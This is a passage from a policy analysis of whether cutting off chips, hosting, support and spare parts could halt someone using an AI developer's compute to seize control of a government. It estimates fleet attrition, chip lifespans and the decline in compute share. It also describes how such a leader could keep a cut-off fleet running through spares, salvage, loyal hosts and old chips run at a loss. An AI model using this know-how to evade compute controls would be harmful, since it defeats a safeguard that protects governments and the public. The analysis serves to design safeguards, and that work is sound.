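Licensing is a safeguard against a seizure of control, but it could also help someone carry one out, because it gives power to whoever issues the licenses. If a federal agency issued them, a leader who had captured the government could keep friendly data centers running and shut down everyone else's. If Nvidia issued them for its own chips, its chief executive could stop about two-thirds of the AI computing in use. Having several issuers only partly solves this. If a chip needed approval from any one of three issuers, it would stop only if all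 three refused, so a leader would need only one ally to keep friendly data centers running. If it needed approval from all three, a leader who controlled one could shut down all rivals.

### Who can reach an installed chip

If an installed chip doesn't need an operating license to run, stopping it requires blocking access to its servers, cutting off its power or entering the building. Several parties may have a legal claim to do so, but few have the means.

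| Party | Possible legal basis | Practical means of stopping the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that owns and runs its data center | Ownership | Complete control |
| Host | Terms of the rental contract | Can close accounts or switch off machines |
| Company that leases out equipment | Default on the lease | Needs access to the site |
| Secured lender | Default on the loan | Needs access to the site |
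| Electric utility | Unpaid bills or a government order | Can cut the grid supply from outside |
| Court | A lawsuit or prosecution | Relies on officers to enforce its orders |
| Chip supplier that is not a host | Usually none after a paid sale | None |

Lenders have a stake in many data centers because chips can serve as collateral. CoreWeave, for example, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia GPUs in 2023. Such a loan normally gives the lender a lien, a claim on the property if the borrower doesn't pay. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, model laws that US states have adopted with small variations, a lender can take equipment after a default or disable it where it stands. It can do this without a court order only if it avoids a "breach of the peace", which usually means it has to stop and go to court if the borrower's staff object. A bankruptcy filing would also generally pause repossession.

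A lien may not apply here, because the borrower is often the host, and its lender can act only if the host breaks the terms of the loan. If an AI company tried to seize control but kept paying its rent, the host could keep repaying its loan, and the lender might have no default to act on. A chip supplier that has given a customer credit could also have a claim, but it would face the same obstacle to repossessing the hardware.

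A utility is better placed than a lender to stop the chips because it can cut power from outside the building. However, regulated utilities generally can't disconnect a paying customer just because they disapprove of it, and some data centers generate part of their own power. A court could order a shutdown regardless of the contracts, but police and other officials would have to enforce the order, and a leader seizing control would be trying to win over, replace or intimidate them. Legal rights over the chips are therefore most useful early in an attempt to seize control, while the government still functions normally.

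Hosts are in a much stronger position than chip suppliers because they already run the machines. Their staff can close a tenant's accounts without visiting the site, and a tenant that sued would have no access to the chips while it waited for a ruling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used nearly half of the five largest developers' computing at the end of 2025. The two companies rent most of their chips, so hosts could have stopped most of that computing without any kill switch.

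### Colossus 1, a fleet that its user does not hold

Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, which holds the chips. The site has about a quarter as much capacity as Anthropic's fleet had at the end of 2025. If Nvidia refused to deal with Anthropic, Colossus 1 could keep serving it, because SpaceX doesn't need Nvidia's permission to run the chips. But if SpaceX cut off access, Anthropic would immediately lose the use of the whole site. It might be able to claim damages, depending on the contract, and a court might eventually restore its access, but it would be without that capacity in the meantime.

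SpaceX would give up a lot of money by cutting Anthropic off, since the whole rental is worth up to about $41 million a day. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price, so a new tenant might pay less. But SpaceX's own AI developer could use the chips and would benefit if a competitor lost them.

That option makes a cut-off less effective against a leader whose own company is a host. SpaceX had about 550,000 H100e at its two Memphis data centers at the end of 2025, more than half of it at Colossus 1. By taking Colossus 1 back, it could expand its own developer's fleet without receiving new chips. Google could add far more capacity this way. If it gave DeepMind its whole running fleet, roughly 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, DeepMind's capacity would grow about 2.5-fold during a cut-off, although Google would have to shut out its cloud customers and stop using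 the chips for its other products.

Anthropic is exposed in another way at Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana, which had around 500,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Amazon both designed and hosts those chips, so in this case the supplier can stop an installed fleet. OpenAI's position is different because Nvidia supplied most of its chips but other companies host them. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on machines that Epoch AI leaves out of OpenAI's fleet because OpenAI has no operational control over them. Counting these machines would add around 25% to OpenAI's total, but a leader at OpenAI could not simply redirect them to a private project.

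Both companies spread their computing across several hosts, so if one host refused service, the rest of the fleet would keep running. Stopping either company's whole fleet would require every host to act, and each would have to decide that the evidence of an attempted seizure justified shutting down one of its largest customers.

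## Support, spare parts and wear

Chip suppliers also fix software, help customers find faults and replace chips that break. They could refuse to do any of this for an installed fleet. Chips fail constantly in large data centers, so a fleet without replacements slowly shrinks.

### What a customer loses when support ends

| Support | Without it | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and library updates | Existing versions keep running | Blocks improvement |
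| Security fixes | Known flaws stay open | None at first, but the risk of a break-in grows |
| Licensed enterprise software | The right to use it ends, and virtual GPUs slow down | Slows some uses |
| The supplier's engineers | The company's own staff diagnose faults | Slows repairs and new installations |
| Warranty replacements | Dead chips leave the fleet for good | Shrinks the fleet gradually |
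| Network parts | Broken links and switches stay broken | Can stop a large training run until staff work around the fault |

Training clusters need frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches and new firmware and drivers, according to *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training runs going through interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 47 planned interruptions in 54 days of training, some of them for firmware upgrades. But a cluster that runs the same programs on the same chips can usually stay on the software and firmware versions it has.

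New hardware needs more support. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, from the Blackwell generation, during the training of a Korean language model in late 2025. Some programs failed at first because Triton, a common tool for writing GPU code, did not yet support the latest version of CUDA. A cut-off just after a new generation arrived would therefore do more harm than one a year later, when developers had fixed most such problems. Even after an early cut-off, some fixes would come from outside Nvidia, because Triton is open source and OpenAI has led its development.

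Nvidia would also struggle to withhold updates from one customer, because anyone can download its drivers and CUDA from its website. Firmware bugs are a harder problem for the customer, because only Nvidia can sign corrected firmware. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) lists firmware bugs as one cause of crashes in a small control processor on Nvidia's recent GPUs. A crash there freezes the whole GPU until someone resets it or reboots the server. Operators can work around this by turning the processor off, as Amazon's cloud division recommends, though this lowers performance somewhat.

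Missing security fixes would matter more to a leader seizing control than to an ordinary company, because the leader's opponents might include intelligence agencies. Taking the fleet off the internet would reduce the danger but would also make the AI harder to use for anything outside the data center.

Nvidia's software licenses give it legal rights that it has few technical means to enforce, and legal terms alone would hardly deter someone prepared to overthrow a government. The CUDA license lets Nvidia end the agreement in certain cases, such as a breach of its terms. The user must then stop using the software and destroy all copies, but nothing in the software enforces this. AI Enterprise, Nvidia's main paid software package, is sold mostly by subscription, and the right to use it ends with the term. The technical check on virtual GPUs allows 20 minutes at full speed before the slowdown,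 according to Nvidia's licensing guide. Customers can run the license server on their own premises, so this check can work without contact with Nvidia until the licenses expire.

Losing the supplier's engineers would slow the diagnosis of difficult faults. Nvidia's Korean staff were part of the five-company group that ran the B200 cluster. The training software once took more than 8 hours to start, and no company could find the cause from its own readings. The group compared readings, discovered that 60 servers were flooding the storage system with small requests, and cut the startup time to under 8 minutes. The fixes were to the training software and the storage system, so the other companies might have found them without Nvidia, though probably later.

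Repairs often depend on the supplier too. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators where repair time depended mainly on the schedule of the outside firm that serviced them. If that firm stopped coming, a server that needed its help would stay broken.

### What the failure records measure

The most detailed public record of GPU lifetimes comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 19,319 of its GPUs, all installed before 2016. A GPU counted as failed the first time it had a memory error it could not correct or lost its connection to the server. Over nearly seven years, 4,220 (22%) failed, 3,093 through memory errors and 1,127 through lost connections. GPUs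 in the upper part of a cabinet, where the air was hotter, tended to fail sooner.

In its first years, Titan had about one GPU failure a week, equal to 0.3% of its 18,688 GPUs a year. Failures began to rise in the second half of 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing 12 servers a day, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues). Each server had one GPU, so at that rate 23% of Titan's GPUs would have failed in a year. The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card that held the GPU, and heat and age made the defect worse.

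Titan's operators needed their supplier's help to deal with these failures. Nvidia had stopped making the part, but by July 2017 Oak Ridge had obtained and installed 9,500 replacements, enough for half the machine. Nvidia also built the model that predicted which GPUs would fail next, and at the peak its predictions were right more than 90% of the time. A customer cut off by its supplier would have had neither the parts nor the model. The 22% figure also underestimates what would have happened without support, because the operators removed many GPUs before they could fail.

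Titan used GPUs from 2012, and its defect may never recur. Researchers still rely on its data because operators of AI fleets seldom publish how long their chips last. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) used the Titan data to test a new method for predicting failures.

For modern AI clusters, most public figures count interruptions to training. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* lists 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, 220 in all. As a yearly rate, that is

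220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

However, the rate of permanent loss in that cluster was probably well below 9%, because some GPUs work again after a reset and one bad GPU can interrupt a run several times.

Meta's later data support a lower figure. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and their high-bandwidth memory caused 205 of the 678 interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, this comes to about 3% of GPUs a year. Servers that fail repeatedly inflate such counts. For example, only seven servers caused the 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations. But Meta also lowered its interruption rate by aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs, which no longer cause interruptions but are lost to the fleet at least for a time.

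*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) tracked 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days on Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100, perhaps because it has more memory, but its other hardware was more reliable. Servers with A100s were available 99.4% of the time and those with H100s 99.3%. The study measured errors and downtime rather than permanent losses, and Delta's staff could still replace GPUs that kept failing. The GPUs were busy only about half the time, so chips that train models around the clock might be less reliable.

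The available evidence for Blackwell is a small sample from Lablup, which recorded 13 hardware failures among 504 GPUs in 55 days, equivalent to an annual rate of 17%. Most needed only a reset or a reboot, and one server accounted for three of the ten failures that Lablup could trace precisely. Lablup describes one GPU that staff had to replace. If it was the only one, the permanent loss was about 1.3% a year, less than a tenth of the failure rate. One replacement is too few to base a forecast on, but the difference shows that failure counts can greatly overstate how many GPUs are permanently lost.

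### How quickly an unrepaired fleet shrinks

The attrition rate is the fraction of a fleet lost each year to failures that nobody repairs or replaces. If it stays constant, the fleet after *t* years is

F(t) = F₀(1 − a)^t

where F₀ is the fleet on the day of the cut-off and *a* is the attrition rate. The table applies the formula to the rates above, treating every failure as a permanent loss except in the Blackwell row.

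| Source of the rate | Attrition rate | Fleet left after two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, first years | 0.3% | 99% | 99% |
| Blackwell cluster, replacement only | 1.3% | 97% | 96% |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 3% | 94% | 91% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 9% | 83% | 75% |
| Titan at its worst | 23% | 59% | 46% |

At a 9% annual loss, the 1.74 million H100e OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would fall by less than 5% in the first six months and to about 1.44 million after two years. Even at Titan's worst rate, the six-month loss would be only about 12%, so wear alone is unlikely to stop a leader who expects to finish within that time.

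The formula's weak point is that it assumes a constant failure rate. Titan's failures peaked after about three and a half years of service, and a forecast based on its first two years would have shown almost no losses. A fleet built mostly in 2025 and 2026 has not reached that age, so the three-year column is much less certain than the figures for the first few months.

Spares delay the decline. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job on hardware like Delta's needs about 5% extra capacity to keep running through failures. An earlier version of their study gives a range of 5% to 20%, depending on how fast the job recovers. A 5% reserve used only to replace dead chips would last about seven months at an attrition rate of 9% a year and about 20 months at 3%. Chips delivered but not yet installed at the cut-off could also be used as replacements.

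Salvage lowers the rate itself. If technicians can restore a fraction *r* of failed accelerators with parts from other broken machines, the effective attrition rate is

a′ = a(1 − r)

If the annual failure rate *a* is 9% and one-third of failures can be repaired, the annual loss rate drops to 6%, and 88% of the fleet remains after two years instead of 83%.

How large *r* could be depends on what breaks. Technicians can swap power supplies, storage drives and network cards, but not a bad stack of high-bandwidth memory, because it is in the same package as the processor. The chip has some spare rows of memory and replaces a faulty row with a spare one after a reset. On Delta, the H100's recovery mechanisms dealt with 92% of uncorrectable memory errors. When the spare rows in one part of the memory run out, the GPU needs replacing.

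Repaired machines also tend to be less reliable than untouched ones. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that, in a training cluster of thousands of GPUs, machines with earlier failures were more likely to fail again even after repair. Operators can work around this by giving the weaker machines less demanding work. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 of Titan's older GPUs would fail every 11 hours on average, compared with every 57 hours on 4,000 of the replacements. They changed the scheduling software so that large jobs mostly got the more reliable GPUs, while small jobs and those that needed no GPU went to the rest. A company under a cut-off could do the same without new parts.

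### Broken parts that idle working chips

A dead part can put working accelerators out of use. If each server has eight GPUs and stops working when one dies, a 9% annual attrition rate with independent failures would leave only 47% of servers working after a year (0.91⁸), although 91% of the GPUs would still be good. Technicians could recover most of that capacity by moving working GPUs out of damaged servers to replace dead ones in others. They would recover less from Nvidia's newer rack systems, where several chips share a board and a dead GPU can make the other chips on its board unusable.

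Networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Most training runs need every GPU to finish each step before any can start the next, so one failed cable or network card can halt the whole job. *MCCL* (2026), which describes communication software for large clusters, estimates that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first network link would fail in less than half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average.

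Such faults stop a run far more often than they destroy capacity. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack switches failed each month and 0.051% of the switches had a critical error or crash. That is about 0.7% of links and 0.6% of switches a year. A failed switch cuts off every server in its rack, but if all racks are the same size, losing 0.6% of switches idles only 0.6% of the fleet. Alibaba avoids even this loss by connecting each server to two switches.

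A cooling failure could idle more chips at once, since accelerators must slow down or shut off when they overheat, but cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's recent data. Pumps, pipes and coolant come from ordinary industrial companies, so a refusal by chip suppliers would not cut off the supply. Among network parts, several companies make Ethernet switches, but only Nvidia makes the NVLink switches that join the GPUs in its racks.

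Better software can keep a damaged cluster working. Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. With the usual method, every GPU stops for 10 minutes after each failure, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into groups that each train a full copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, its group drops out for repair while the others continue, and productive time rises to 80%. Meta wrote this software itself, so a supplier could not take it back.

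Smaller operators can absorb fewer server failures. Lablup's cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares, and its training job could not start with fewer than 60. A fourth broken server would have stopped the job until someone repaired a server or the developers rewrote the job's setup for a smaller cluster.

Inference copes with chip failures more easily than training does because a company can run many separate copies of a model, and a fault in one doesn't affect the others. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that, even within a copy, software on Huawei's cloud could drop a failed chip and resume in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a full restart. In the paper's tests, the model lost little accuracy when a chip failure removed 1/32 of its expert modules (parts that each handle some of the text). Wear would therefore affect a leader who mainly needed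 to run existing models less than one who needed to train new ones.

### Lithography machines need their maker

A supplier can cripple other kinds of installed equipment by withdrawing support. ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines make their light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and the machine needs regular cleaning, adjustment and new parts. ASML keeps engineers near its customers' factories to do this work. In 2024, it earned about €6.5 billion, nearly a quarter of its revenue, from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold.

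An accelerator has no comparable routine. It has almost no moving parts and uses up no materials, and another GPU can usually take over if one fails. A chip factory has a limited number of lithography machines, so it loses much more when one stops, and its staff can't easily replace the maker's knowledge and parts.

American policy already uses chip factories' dependence on equipment makers to keep their machines running. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a license, and American equipment makers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would go further by restricting the servicing of chipmaking machines already installed in certain Chinese factories as well as the sale of new ones. It would also press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the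 same limits.

Such a ban works gradually, because a factory can stockpile parts before it begins, train its own technicians and take components from idle machines. An AI company could do much the same with its GPUs, but the factory will probably run out of workarounds sooner because so many of its parts come only from the machines' maker.

Servicing also gives ASML more leverage over TSMC than sales of new machines alone would. If ASML withdrew its engineers, TSMC's production of advanced chips would fall as machines broke down or drifted out of adjustment. The shortage would affect every AI developer waiting for new accelerators, but accelerators already in data centers would keep running.

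## How long older chips stay useful

Most chips in a fleet would keep working for several years without replacement, but a working chip can still be out of date. People who disagree about how long accelerators last are often measuring different things, either the time until a chip fails or the time until it is out of date.

| Lifetime | When it ends | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The chip fails and nobody can repair it | Cloud companies have retired GPUs after seven to nine years, while they still worked |
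| Economic | Running the chip costs more than its work is worth | A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, still earn more than they cost to run |
| Frontier | Developers stop training leading models on the design | Recent designs reached this point a median of 3.9 years after release |

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's Azure retired its V100s after eight.

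A leader who only needs to run existing models can use a chip until it breaks. Training new models that match rivals' best gets harder once a chip is past its frontier lifetime. The economic lifetime matters most to companies that have to make a profit.

### Epoch AI's study of frontier lifespan

Epoch AI defines a chip design's frontier lifespan as the time from the chip's public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI matched its database of models to its database of hardware, left out consumer graphics cards, and found 149 frontier models trained on 14 chip designs.

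A chip design that developers still use has no end date yet, so Epoch AI excluded any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months. Among designs at least as new as the V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017, Epoch AI found that 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next on the same design were seven months or less. The rule removed two designs and left 12.

| Designs | Number | Median lifespan | Range |
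|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6–4.5 years |

Epoch AI puts more weight on the newer designs because each was used to train 9.3 frontier models on average, compared with 2.1 for the older ones. Large industrial training runs began with the V100, and future runs will probably resemble those more than earlier ones.

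Five designs are a small sample. The estimate may also be too low because it leaves out designs still in use, which are more likely to include an unusually long-lived one. Publication dates can make it too high, since they can fall weeks or months after training ends. Epoch AI also doesn't know which chips trained some of the models. In an older count of 88 frontier models, it found nine whose unknown hardware could affect the results, but it expects the effect to be small.

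The 3.9 years start when a design is released, so a company that buys later gets less of them:

remaining frontier time = design's frontier lifespan − design's age at purchase

A company that bought a typical design at release would have 3.9 years of useful life, and one that bought it two years later would have 1.9. Across the full range of lifespans, the later buyer would have between four months and two and a half years.

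Zeoli calculates that if a fleet grows by 50% a year, 61% of its chips are no more than two years old, compared with 33% in a fleet that doesn't grow. A fast-growing developer would therefore have bought most of its chips recently when a cut-off began. The fleet would then age, because no new chips would be added.

A chip's frontier lifespan usually ends because developers can get a newer design for their largest runs, though the old chips can still do the same arithmetic. A company cut off from new chips would have to keep training on the ones it had. Whether its models still ranked among the world's ten largest would depend on how many chips it could use, how long it ran them and how much computing capacity its rivals had added.

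### The depreciation dispute

The best-known argument about chip lifetimes is about accounting. A company that buys an expensive machine spreads the cost over the machine's expected useful life, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but only $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profits even if the chip and the business are unchanged.

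The large cloud companies mostly assume that their chips will stay useful for five or six years. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, thinks this is too long. He estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). His main reason is that Nvidia brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). Burry's fund had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if investors agreed with him.

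In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. He relies partly on an unnamed Google architect, who said that heat and electrical stress limit GPUs at 60% to 70% utilization to one or two years, or three at most. Kshirsagar also notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100, which could make a three-year-old chip uncompetitive even if it still works.

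The claim about heat and stress looks wrong. Zeoli traces it to a single post from 2024 and says Alphabet's head of infrastructure reported seven- and eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization. Failure records don't support the claim either, since Zeoli counts only six physical replacements among the 1,056 GPUs in the Delta study. The argument from competition is stronger because it doesn't depend on chips breaking.

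*The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports an estimate by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years. In his figures, an H100 makes $36,000 in its second year but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, disagrees and told shareholders that the company's chips and servers last five to six years.

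Zeoli's calculation is much more favorable to old chips. In his example, an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, brings in about $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, then about $12,000 a year if it rents for $2.35 an hour. Much of the disagreement is probably about which costs to subtract. Brightman's definition of economic life includes the purchase price and the cost of capital, while Zeoli deducts only the cash cost of keeping the chip running.

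Brightman's method suits an investor deciding whether to buy a chip. Zeoli's is better for someone who already owns one, because switching the chip off doesn't recover the purchase price. This applies to the whole fleet of a company whose supply of new chips has been cut off. Even if Burry is right that the accounts are too optimistic, the chips would still be worth running.

### Rental prices in 2026

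If chips became obsolete after about three years, the rent for an H100, which first shipped in 2022, should have kept falling in 2026. At the end of 2025, that seemed to be happening. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a follow-up from Princeton CITP, Kshirsagar noted that H100 rents had dropped from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10. He argued that H100s and A100s were earning little more than their running costs, and that H100s would become uneconomic in power-limited data centers as Blackwell chips spread.

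By most measures, rents went up instead. The one-year contract price that SemiAnalysis tracks rose from its October low of $1.70 an hour to $2.35 by March 2026. In April, the middle half of one-year prices ran from $2.10 to $2.70, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In late November, the data company Silicon Data put the H100 at about $3.11, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報.

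These numbers measure different things, so they shouldn't be joined into one trend line. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that actual transactions in mid-October averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with surveys of contracts, barely changed between December 2025 ($2.81) and March 2026 ($2.80). CoreWeave, however, said its prices for A100- and H100-generation chips rose 30% to 50% in the third quarter.

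The A100 is a better test of the three-year claim because it is older. Amazon's cloud charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and Zeoli finds that one now rents for $1.02 to $1.58. Running it costs about $0.40 an hour, so a six-year-old chip still rents for at least two and a half times its running cost. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that in August CoreWeave disclosed an A100 contract lasting into 2029, when the design will be nine years old.

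The chip rental market may have moved into oversupply at the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11. Brokers also told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they didn't need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). H100 rents had not yet fallen in the week to November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the oversupply lasts, a company facing a cut-off would find it easier to rent replacements than it would have in the spring.

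### Why shortage keeps old chips in use

When anyone can rent a new chip, renters won't pay more for an old one than the same work would cost on the new one. If an H100 does half the work of a newer chip that rents for $6 an hour, its rent can't stay above $3 for long. This limit disappears when the new chips are sold out, because renters then have to choose between an old chip and no chip, and they will pay up to what the work is worth to them.

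That is roughly what happened in 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that companies unable to get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to H100s, and that one index of H100 rental prices rose 22% in a month. Nvidia's Kress said in August that supply would remain a constraint until at least January 2028, the end of the company's 2028 fiscal year.

Some demand for old chips would exist even without a shortage. SemiAnalysis finds that H100s can offer the best value for certain training work. The research firm Alpine Macro argues that, for inference, a larger number of old chips can often replace fewer new ones. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) adds that models with freely downloadable weights give owners of older GPUs something cheap and useful to run, though Ornn sells data on GPU prices and has an interest in that market.

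Tighter lending, rather than the chips' usefulness, may explain part of the rise in rents. The financial site ZeroHedge suggested that lenders had become less willing to lend against chips, so companies that would have bought them had to rent instead.

A company cut off by its suppliers would face a chip shortage even if the rest of the market didn't. Its old chips would be worth more to it than to anyone else because it couldn't replace them. An ordinary firm might retire an A100 when rental income no longer covered the running cost of $0.40 an hour, or when a better chip could use the space. A leader trying to take over a country would have no better chip to install, and could keep running the A100 at a loss as part of the cost of the takeover.

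Those costs are small for the industry. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e had all been H100s that it owned, running them nonstop at $0.40 an hour would have cost about $6 billion a year. Renting the same number at March's contract price would have cost about $36 billion. A leader whose company rents its chips would therefore need far more money, or hosts willing to wait for payment.

### Sites with fixed power

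Electricity makes up only about $0.05 of the hourly cost of running an A100, so its price rarely forces a chip into retirement. The amount available can. At a site that is already using all its power, an old chip takes up electricity that a newer one would use better. If new chips do *e* times as much work per watt, and the owner replaces the chips that use a share *s* of the site's power, then

new capacity = old capacity × (1 − *s* + *s* × *e*)

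Replacing half the site with chips that are twice as efficient raises its capacity by 50%, and replacing all of it doubles the capacity.

*e* depends heavily on the work the chips do. The 2025 growth in OpenAI's fleet implies that H100e per watt rose only about 1.3-fold, although that compares whole fleets a year apart rather than one chip design with the next. Kshirsagar cites a roughly 25-fold gain for Blackwell over older chips. SemiAnalysis finds that Blackwell can produce 30 times as many tokens (pieces of text) per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier, but better software accounts for some of that gain, and the comparison isn't per watt.

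Rental prices give another way to estimate the pressure on owners to replace older chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000. In early September they rented for $3.28 and $6.75 an hour, so a site full of B200s would have earned about 1.4 times as much per watt as one full of H100s. By late November, the B200 rented for $9.52 and the H100 for about $3.11 on a different index, which raised the ratio to a little over two. The owner would still have to pay for the B200s out of the difference, which helps explain why so many H100s remain in service.

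A shortage of electricity can also keep old chips in use. New ones may need different buildings and cooling, as Rajgopal notes, so an owner can't always put them where the old ones stood. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) observes that companies rarely move a rack once it is installed. When a contract ends, the owner can rent the rack out again or leave it switched off, and almost any rent above the running cost is better than nothing.

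A company cut off from new chips would have little reason to unplug its old ones unless it had newer chips in storage to replace them. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, some for sites that had no electricity ready for them. A company with racks like these could shut down its oldest chips and use their power for the new ones. Rivals that could still buy chips could make this swap with every new generation, and so pull ahead without any additional electricity.

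## How quickly a fleet that stops growing falls behind

A company cut off from new chips could keep all its existing ones working, but its compute share, or fraction of the world's running capacity, would fall as other companies added more. A fleet with a 10% share would drop to 5% once the world's capacity had doubled.

### How fast the world's capacity is growing

How quickly a fleet that stops growing falls behind depends on how fast the world's total stock of computing capacity grows. Published figures often give the capacity added in a quarter or a year instead. Epoch AI estimates both, as well as the growth of some developers' fleets.

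| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 3.3-fold | 2022 to 2025 |
| World stock | About 3-fold | 2025 |
| World stock | 2.6-fold | Latest year, published November 2026 |
| Yearly additions | 2.7-fold | 2025 compared with 2024 |
| Quarterly additions | About 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| OpenAI's fleet | About 4-fold | 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic's fleet | Nearly 6-fold | 2025 |

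If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Suppose the world had 1 unit of capacity at the end of 2024 and tripled it to 3 in 2025, adding 2 units. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, 5 units are added in 2026, bringing the stock to 8, or 2.7 times the previous total. Another 12.5 units are added in 2027, and the stock grows 2.6-fold. The 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI published in November is close to this. A factor of 3 therefore fits a cut-off at the end of 2025, and about 2.6 is a better guess for one that starts now.

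Additions rose roughly 6-fold in 2023, when the H100 arrived, and Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed again since 2024. The signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because the data end before Nvidia recorded any sales of its Rubin chips.

The figures for individual developers are less certain. OpenAI's power disclosures imply that its fleet grew from 103,000 H100e to 386,000 during 2024 and then more than quadrupled in 2025. The estimate based on its cloud spending shows only about 3.2-fold growth in 2025, because it starts from a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.19 million a year later, but the first number is based on spending and the second mostly on power capacity, so the implied growth could be quite wrong.

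There are no fleet estimates for 2026 yet, only spending estimates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Better chips normally make capacity grow faster than spending, but higher rents in 2026 have probably offset some of that.

Announced capacity is a poor substitute for these estimates. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) reported that the company had already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. That is about five times the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. Most of the difference was future capacity, and a cut-off could stop delivery of the chips meant for it.

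### The compute-share formula

If a company gets no new chips and loses a constant fraction of its fleet each year, its compute share after *t* years is

s(t) = s₀ × [(1 − a) ÷ G]^t

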